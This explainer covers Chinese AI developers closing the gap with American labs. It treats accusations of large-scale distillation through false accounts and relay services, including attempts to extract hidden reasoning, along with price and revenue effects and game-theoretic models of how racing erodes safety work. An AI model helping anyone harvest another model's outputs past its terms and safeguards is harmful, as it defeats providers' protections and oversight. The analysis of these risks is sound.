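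More accusations followed. Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, between April 22 and June 5, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September it tied more than 23 million to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The same month, the FBI and two other American agencies issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, as listed by Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies allege that the activity began by late 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew of it, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

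The published evidence is mostly counts of accounts and exchanges, with descriptions of what the users asked for. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release, which looks more like systematic collection than ordinary use. But the underlying logs are private, and SCSP, which is sympathetic to the accusation, warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. Many users in China also reach Claude through relay services that hide where a request comes from, and using a relay doesn't prove that a customer is training a model.

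Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. This reply doesn't address the American complaint, which is about false accounts and broken terms of use. Chinese officials were less absolute in private. Reuters found that at a meeting in July, they said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

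DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when it told the referees of its Nature paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, as Scientific American reported. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some AI-generated text. Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions in November 2026.

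### Can distillation explain Kimi K3?

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The volume of copied text supports the second view, at least for pre-training. If each of the 23 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 46 billion. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 700 times as many. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, they could not have replaced the pre-training that a model of K3's size needs, and Moonshot would still have needed the chips for it. The exchanges could have made a large difference after pre-training, when developers teach specific skills with far less data.

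The timing also counts against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July. Yet K3 beat Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 outperformed Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot itself published. A model that learns from another can surpass it by learning from several models or through further training, but that further training is the developer's own work.

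Still, recent delays suggest that distillation matters a good deal. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, one person told Reuters. A person familiar with Moonshot said the same safeguards had slowed its work, and the company has begun to distill models from Google and Meta instead. The Decoder also suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if American models refuse to demonstrate the most dangerous techniques, because a model trained on their answers wouldn't learn those techniques from them.

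Most plausibly, Moonshot built a strong base model with its own engineering and rented American chips, then used distillation to improve it quickly. This fits Thezvi's judgment that K3 was further behind in pre-training than in what came after. As SCSP acknowledges, test scores cannot show how much each factor contributed, because a model scores the same however it acquired a skill.

### Dependent and independent followers

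The proportions matter for safety because they determine what a leader loses by waiting. Suppose an American company finishes a model and tests it for *d* months before releasing it. A dependent follower, which has to learn from the released model, matches it *k* months after the release. An independent follower reaches the same level *m* months after the leader finished, regardless of when the leader releases the model.

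lead after release, dependent follower = *k*

lead after release, independent follower = *m* − *d*

If *k* is four months and *m* is six, a company that tests for one month leads the dependent follower by four months and the independent one by five. If it tests for four months, it still leads the dependent follower by four months but leads the independent one by only two. Extra testing doesn't shorten the lead over a rival that can't start until the release. People who worry about testing usually assume an independent rival, against which each month of testing uses up a month of the lead.

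Real followers are a mix of dependent and independent, and a dependent follower doesn't need to learn from any particular company's models. When OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot turned to Google and Meta. One careful company therefore gains little from holding back a model if another American company releases one that is nearly as good. Holding back a model also doesn't change a follower's dependence on rented chips, which lasts as long as the rental does.

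Chinese developers can also become less dependent on American technology. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on the technique would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, and Z.ai's data center gives it computing power that Washington can't cut off. The restrictions of late 2026 will test how independent these developers have become. The newsletter essay *AI* (Parekh, 2026) suggests that the American lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six. If it does, it will be hard to tell whether the loss of teacher models or the loss of chips was responsible, because Chinese developers are losing both at once.

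## What have cheap models done to prices and revenue?

Cheap Chinese models have helped lower American developers' prices, mainly for models below the very best. But OpenAI and Anthropic were still growing fast in autumn 2026, and each company's revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third. Anthropic's profit margin shrank, which the company blames mainly on expensive short-term computing.

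### Prices for the same volume

Developers charge separately for input, the text a customer sends, and output, the text the model writes. A million output tokens is roughly 750,000 words. The table uses list prices that Fortune published in July 2026, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), and adds Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5.

| Model | Developer | Price per million output tokens | Fable costs this many times as much |
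| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $15 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $10 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $4.40 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | $0.87 | 57 |

Anthropic kept the $50 price when it released Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The 57-fold difference is between Anthropic's best model and a weaker one. Kimi K3, a closer match for Fable, costs about a third as much as Fable but one and a half times as much as Sonnet 5, so a Chinese model isn't always cheaper.

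Open weights lower prices whatever country a model comes from, because any cloud company can run a published model and sell access to it. In July, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its small V4-Flash model and the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. The host didn't pay to train the model, so its price only had to cover running costs. Unless the host was selling at a loss, DeepSeek's higher price probably covered its running costs too, though not necessarily development.

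Cheap models still cost money to develop. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report describes leading Chinese developers as running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidized computing. A price war inside China has also kept margins thin.

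These prices may not last. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House report. Tencent News' *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事* (2026) reported that Moonshot has sought up to 30 percent of what cloud companies earn from K3.

### The cost of a finished task

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many tokens or often fails. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the cost of running each model through its set of tasks. The Economist reported that the average task in July cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 with K3 and $2.75 with Fable. K3's output price was 30 percent of Fable's, but its cost per task was 35 percent, possibly because K3 needs somewhat more tokens for the same task.

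Failed attempts matter more. If a customer repeats a task until the model gets it right, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is:

cost per finished task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success

The example below treats the Artificial Analysis figures as the cost of one attempt. The success rates are invented. In one case a program checks the answer at almost no cost, and in the other an employee paid $50 an hour spends 12 minutes checking it, which costs $10.

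| Model | One attempt | Assumed success rate | Finished task, automatic check | Finished task, human check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.75 | 90% | $3.06 | $14.17 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.95 | 80% | $1.19 | $13.69 |
| DeepSeek's best model | $0.04 | 60% | $0.07 | $16.73 |

DeepSeek's model is about 45 times cheaper than Fable with automatic checking, but it is the most expensive of the three with a human check, because the employee's time costs far more than the tokens. An unnoticed mistake could cost even more.

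This is one reason companies divide work among several models. Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, uses Fable to plan the work, open-weight models to carry it out and OpenAI's Sol to review the results, according to ChinaTechNews. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, estimated that building a web browser from scratch would cost just over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone. Splitting the job between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own Composer model cost $1,339. Cursor sells Composer, so it has an interest in that comparison, but the cheaper option still used Opus, an American model, for part of the job.

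### How widely companies use Chinese models

The most quoted adoption figures come from the marketplace OpenRouter. In May 2026 its customers used about as many tokens from the top Chinese developers as from the top American ones. The Economist reported that in June use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled. The American developers therefore lost share even though use of their models grew, and the Chinese developers would have had about 64 percent of the combined total. Juniper Research, a consultancy, put the American share of work on OpenRouter at about 30 percent, down from about 70 percent the year before, according to TechRadar's *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper*.

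Shares of tokens are also a poor guide to shares of revenue. One investor told Axios that open-source models might eventually handle 95 percent of companies' requests. Suppose DeepSeek V4-Pro handled that 95 percent, Anthropic's Fable handled the rest, and every request were the same length. At July's output prices, Anthropic would still collect about three-quarters of the revenue. Actual spending on OpenRouter shows a similar pattern. Liu reported that Chinese models took the largest share in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

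OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who pay by the token and can change models by editing a few lines of settings. Its data leave out people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude and companies that buy directly from a model's developer or through a cloud provider. Cloud platforms alone brought in more than 40 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported by Tencent News. Big companies also switch models slowly because they have to repeat security reviews and rebuild the processes that depend on a model. But OpenRouter's data also leave out anyone who runs a downloaded Chinese model on their own servers, so they undercount the use of both Chinese and American models.

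A survey by the research firm IDC covers some of that hidden use. Of 260 decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees, 47 percent said their company used a Chinese model for at least one purpose, and one in five reported extensive use.

The House chairs' investigation gives the most detail on individual companies. Over seven months, their committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of Cursor. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one could take six months.

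Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. A company can therefore use Chinese models heavily without paying their developers, while an American developer may lose the revenue it would have earned from the same work.

The House Select Committee on China's press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the findings of committee chairs who want to limit companies' use of Chinese models. The chairs concluded that companies choose these models for their cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customization, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. The company evidence supports the point about motives, but it can't show how common the practice is, because the committees picked companies that were already known to use Chinese models.

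### Price cuts and price rises

In August 2026 OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent. Less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the cuts, Anthropic dropped a plan to raise Sonnet 5's price by half in September, from $2 to $3 per million input tokens and from $10 to $15 per million output tokens. The Stack noted that Anthropic gave no reason, so any link to OpenAI's cuts or to Chinese competition is inferred from the timing.

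More price cuts followed in September. According to Tencent News, OpenAI released GPT-6 at half the previous price, and Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 at 20 percent less than its predecessor. The same article reports that companies paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens, down 41 percent from $1.15 in March, but gives no source for the figure. The average also falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no developer changes its prices.

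Some discounts don't appear in published prices. ChinaTechNews reported that Marty Kausas, who runs the customer support company Pylon, estimates that one AI vendor alone gave his company about $1.6 million in free tokens in 2026.

Anthropic has also raised costs for some customers. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic ends a large customer's discount once the customer reaches the usage limit in its contract, so the customer has to negotiate a new agreement or pay more, and that OpenAI is more flexible. Anthropic has replaced fixed monthly fees of $40 or $200 per user with a lower fee plus a charge for usage. NPI Financial, which advises companies on technology purchases, expected this change to raise the total cost for most companies, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

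These moves suggest that Anthropic cuts prices where customers have a close substitute and holds prices where it thinks they don't. Fable stayed at $50, while Opus became cheaper and Sonnet avoided a price rise.

### Revenue and profit

A price cut reduces revenue unless usage grows enough to offset it. A developer needs 25 percent more usage to keep the same revenue after a 20 percent cut, and five times the usage after an 80 percent cut. Keeping the same profit takes even more usage. If running a model costs a tenth of the old price, an 80 percent cut shrinks the margin on each token from 90 percent of the old price to 10 percent, so usage would have to rise to nine times its old level.

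So far, usage has grown fast enough to keep revenue rising at both companies.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth over the second quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | 19% | −150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. The companies have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The adjusted margins exclude share-based pay, and Anthropic's also excludes certain charges for charitable donations.

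Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it amended on November 2. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) imply that the increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

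Price cuts directly explain little of that slowdown. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. With the same usage but without that reduction, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent. The estimate doesn't include the effect of customers leaving for a cheaper model or of extra usage that the lower prices attracted.

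Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers it already had a year earlier were now paying about nine times as much in total. Some of them may have moved routine work to Chinese models, but growth in their other spending with Anthropic far outweighed any loss.

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss primarily to $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than computing bought years ahead, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The price reductions accounted for a smaller amount, $600 million, but Anthropic would have roughly broken even if it had kept that money without losing any usage.

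OpenAI cut prices more aggressively and its growth picked up. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits demand for its newer models and business products. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss still grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. Advertising can't account for much of the growth, since in August OpenAI expected it to bring in about $1 billion a year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that the company reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, which is a reason for caution about its projections.

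### Chinese rivals, American rivals and falling costs

Anthropic's weaker quarter seems to owe more to competition from OpenAI than from Moonshot or DeepSeek. Developers on OpenRouter had spent more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's for 133 weeks in a row. That streak ended in the week of September 7, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-6 models, according to Tencent News. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers several explanations for the slowdown, none of which involves a Chinese model. They include unpopular versions of Opus, Fable's data retention terms and the quality of OpenAI's Astra.

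Chinese models more plausibly explain the pressure on prices. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by steering staff toward Kimi and GLM models. The same month, an early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. Both statements predate Kimi K3, so customers were already looking for cheaper models before Chinese models came close to the frontier. In September, K3 became available on Amazon's cloud, which let large companies use a Chinese model through accounts they already used for Claude.

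Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share, because a buyer can point to the free model when negotiating with OpenAI or Anthropic. An American model could have the same effect. In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model so far. If it proves good enough for routine work, restrictions on Chinese models would remove only part of the pressure on prices.

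Prices would have fallen even without new rivals, because the same ability takes less computing each year. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold annual gain in training efficiency. If that gain came equally from smaller models and less training data, the active parameters needed for a given ability, and therefore the computing for each token, would fall by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year. Over six months, running a model of the same ability would become about 36 percent cheaper. That is close to the 41 percent fall in the price companies reportedly paid, although the calculation is crude and ignores changes in what customers bought. A company without rivals could keep these savings as profit, so competition still affects how much of them customers receive.

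Vox's *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) suggests that Chinese competition could turn frontier AI into a low-margin business. Investors had expected the huge cost of building a leading model to keep competitors out, but companies like Moonshot have shown that it may not. Anthropic's results don't show such a collapse in profits yet, since its adjusted profit rose slightly in dollars even as its margin fell. But the company acknowledges in its prospectus that many of its large customers have no long-term contract. Those customers could move their work quickly if a cheaper model became good enough.

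## Why might a close rival lead a company to cut safety work?

Safety work takes time, and a company with a close rival may lose first place by doing it. In the best-known model of an AI race, the leader's level of safety is proportional to its lead. In newer models, the danger comes from the prize for arriving first and the risk each company imposes on the others, and one of these models implies that a leader is more willing to slow down when its lead is small. In theory, then, a close rival can reduce safety but does not always do so. An experiment with human players offers weak evidence that the player who is behind takes more risks.

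### The precipice model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so cutting safety by 0.1 helps a team as much as being 0.1 more capable. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference because their AI is never used.

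A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how bad a rival's win is compared with a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. The follower can win only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's, so it compares two payoffs:

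follower undercuts and wins: just under *s* − Δ

follower lets the leader win: (1 − *e*) × *s*

Undercutting pays if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. Safety can't exceed 1, so:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the follower would undercut the leader. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower would get 0.1 either way and have no reason to undercut. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.25 to avoid being undercut, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to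 75 percent.

| Lead | Leader's safety if enmity is 0.8 | Chance of disaster | Leader's safety if enmity is 0.4 | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 88% | 0.25 | 75% |

The formula gives the safest outcome that both teams would stick to. Less safe outcomes are also possible, but the leader never has to go below a safety level of Δ, because at that level it wins even if the follower takes no precautions.

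Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their calculation uses only the follower's, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader on safety. If the model applied to the United States and China, a leading American company's level of safety would depend on how much its Chinese rival minded coming second. A company that does good business selling a cheap model a few months behind the frontier may not mind much.

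More teams make this race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 and enmity is 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Knowing rivals' capabilities can also increase the danger. When two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 percent. AI companies are closer to the informed teams, since they can test each other's models as soon as they come out.

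### The assumptions behind the formula

The result depends heavily on the race having a single finish line. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that moving first may give only a weak advantage because latecomers can benefit from the leader's research without paying for it. A company that can regain first place next year loses less by falling behind today. But the paper also says that even in a perpetual race, a leader has less incentive to trade safety for speed when its lead is large, which agrees with the precipice model.

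The size of the prize also affects how much safety work companies cut. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by the winner to give away part of its profits. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the companies regard money going to the chosen causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, which they still prefer to a rival keeping it. An enmity of 0.8 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5, so a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.25. An ordinary market in which the runner-up also makes good profits would have a similar effect.

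Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety slows a team down at a fixed rate. If each unit of safety slowed the team half as much, the same lead would allow twice as much safety, up to the maximum of 1. In practice, the slowdown depends on the kind of safety work. Testing before a release delays it, but a research team working alongside the model's developers may not, so the formula fits testing time better than it fits staff.

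Finally, a disaster in the model hurts every team equally, but many real safety failures hurt the company responsible more than its rivals, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. A company that expects such harm from its own failures has a reason to be careful regardless of the size of its lead.

### Why three companies might rush

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much faster companies develop AI when they compete than they would under a common rule. The model covers a critical period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing to spend on making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. Companies in the model therefore can't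 cut their safety budgets, but they can leave less time for safety research to produce results before more dangerous models arrive.

In the main scenario, three racing companies get through the critical period in 18 months. If a common rule set the research share to maximize their combined payoff, the period would last 69 months.

| Scenario | Computing spent on capability research | Critical period | Probability of catastrophe |
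| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the harm its speed does | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early brings no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share he reports.

The companies rush for two reasons. First, a catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys the future profits of all three, but each company considers only its own loss, a third of the total, when deciding how fast to go. Second, they are competing for a commercial prize. A month's head start improves a company's odds of winning only by reducing its rivals' odds, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from rushing.

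The size of the effect comes from asking how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) before a company will accept it. Under the common rule the answer is 0.25 percentage points, because the only cost of waiting is that profits arrive later. A racing company bears that cost too, and also loses 2.5 points' worth of its chance at the prize. Since it counts only a third of the harm it would prevent, the delay has to be three times as effective to be worth the cost:

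3 × (0.25 + 2.5) ≈ 8.3 points for each month of delay

A racing company therefore requires 33 times as much risk reduction as the common rule does. The contest and shared risk multiply each other, so removing either one slows the race a great deal, and nobody can say exactly how much of the danger each one causes. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but removing it after shared risk closes only 39 percent.

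### Restraint by one company, openness by all

If one of Gan's three companies adopts the common rule's pace alone, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of the gain comes from the restrained company's own models, which almost stop adding to the danger. The probability would fall to about 61 percent even if the other two carried on as before. The rest of the gain comes from those two slowing down somewhat, from a research share of 50 percent to 35, though they still compete with each other for the prize. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, since each would gain by breaking it.

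Extra safety research also reduces risk less while the race continues. When every company's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of computing in Gan's model, the companies respond by putting all the rest into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also applied.

Full openness would slow every company to the pace of the common rule. If all companies published their capability findings immediately, they would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, which would end the contest between them. Each company would also weigh the risk differently. Its research would advance everyone's models, bringing forward its own profits and increasing the danger in the same proportion, so it would make the same trade-off as the industry as a whole.

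Chinese open-weight releases differ greatly from this. Moonshot publishes finished models rather than each finding as it makes it, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best work private. A one-sided release helps competitors catch up without removing anyone's reason to stay ahead. Gan also warns that delays and private research would weaken the effect, and does not account for foreign rivals.

### How far to trust the numbers

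Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to race this hard, but it isn't evidence that real companies do.

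Some conclusions depend more on the inputs than others. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent. But the contest then explains less than half of the gap, averaged over the two orders of removal, compared with 65 percent in the main scenario. If the probability at full speed is below about 12 percent, shared risk and impatience would make companies race at the assumed speed even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, although the researchers were not asked about this scenario.

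A Chinese company that caught up could be treated as a fourth company in the race. With four companies in the model, the critical period shrinks to 14.6 months and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. However, Gan gives every company the same computing power, and a Chinese developer with far fewer chips would probably have a smaller effect. The companies in the model also earn nothing from customers during the critical period, so it can't account for price cuts. Studying how cheaper computing and customer demand affect safety spending would require a different kind of model.

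### More competitors, less for safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work), while safety work makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. The technology then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

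Once enough companies are racing to build AI, each keeps going even though it expects success to leave it worse off. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI and build it anyway. It also gives a company a selfish reason to support rules that bind both it and its rivals.

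The effect of extra resources depends on the same threshold. They always speed up development. When there are few companies, they can also make it safer, because each company can put more into both speed and safety, but when there are many, they add to the risk. A company that can credibly commit to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. This is more encouraging than Gan's result, where rivals may slow down or speed up depending on the size of the prize.

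This analysis fits the Chinese case imperfectly. The model's main result is about splitting a fixed pool of resources among competitors, but Moonshot and DeepSeek added chips, money and engineers of their own. The result also concerns the number of competitors, and a rival can get closer without changing that number.

### When two rivals can slow down together

Companies in the precipice model choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies rivals that can observe each other and stop. It finds that when disaster is likely enough relative to profits, each wants to stop only if the other does.

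In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) go further by modeling two companies that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises steadily at a fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold, but if it moves above, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability rises.

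In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is the same at any point above the threshold. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the risk is lower than this gain, racing is worth it and they can't sustain a slower pace. A company that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. If the risk is higher than this loss, a company would rather slow down even if its rival is determined to race. Between the two limits, both racing and restraint can last, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

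For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both companies would be better off keeping pace with safety, but if each expects the other to race, both will race. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rose to 0.9, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same risk would rule out a permanent race.

In this model, a leader is more willing to slow down when its lead is small. The precipice model has the opposite result, because there a lead is time the leader can spend on safety and still finish first. Here, when the leader slows down, the follower races until it draws level, so the leader gives up its whole lead and has less to lose if that lead is small. In the example, with a discount rate of 3, the formulas imply that a leader at the safety threshold will slow down if its lead is less than about 0.29 and keep racing if it is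 larger.

Which model fits better depends on what AI companies are competing for. If the first company to reach some level of AI keeps the market permanently, a close rival is dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest. If companies earn profits year after year and a disaster would end them, a close rival may make a truce easier. The 2026 market looks more like the second case, with customers switching between AI models every few months. But companies that expect AI to take over AI research may believe they are in the first kind of race, and they will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

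Fudenberg and Koh's model also differs from the precipice model in that secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals can see a model only after its release, a company can race in private and build a lead before anyone responds. With *g* at one-half, six months of secret racing produces a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In practice, companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

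In the model, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the companies do, so it does not cover decisions about safety budgets. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model about companies, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

In both the precipice model and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower is less careful than the leader. In the precipice model, when the leader has a lead of 0.4 and a safety level of 0.5, the follower's safety level is only 0.1. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium of restraint, the follower races until it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested whether people behave similarly.

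Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had played unsafely risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. For a player who always chose the unsafe option, that risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

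The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, who chose the unsafe option 58 percent of the time overall and 56 percent even in the group with the highest risk. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, or that a person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices.

The paper's title overstates its evidence, because the result about falling behind is fragile and came from a later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent. For a player with an even chance of choosing the unsafe option, being one step further behind would raise that chance to about 57 percent. The estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis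 leaves out players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimated effect reverses, and being ahead is associated with more risk-taking.

If the finding carries over to AI companies, it applies more to the follower than to the leader, and so more to Moonshot or DeepSeek than to Anthropic or OpenAI. The experiment left out the shared danger that is central to the models, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

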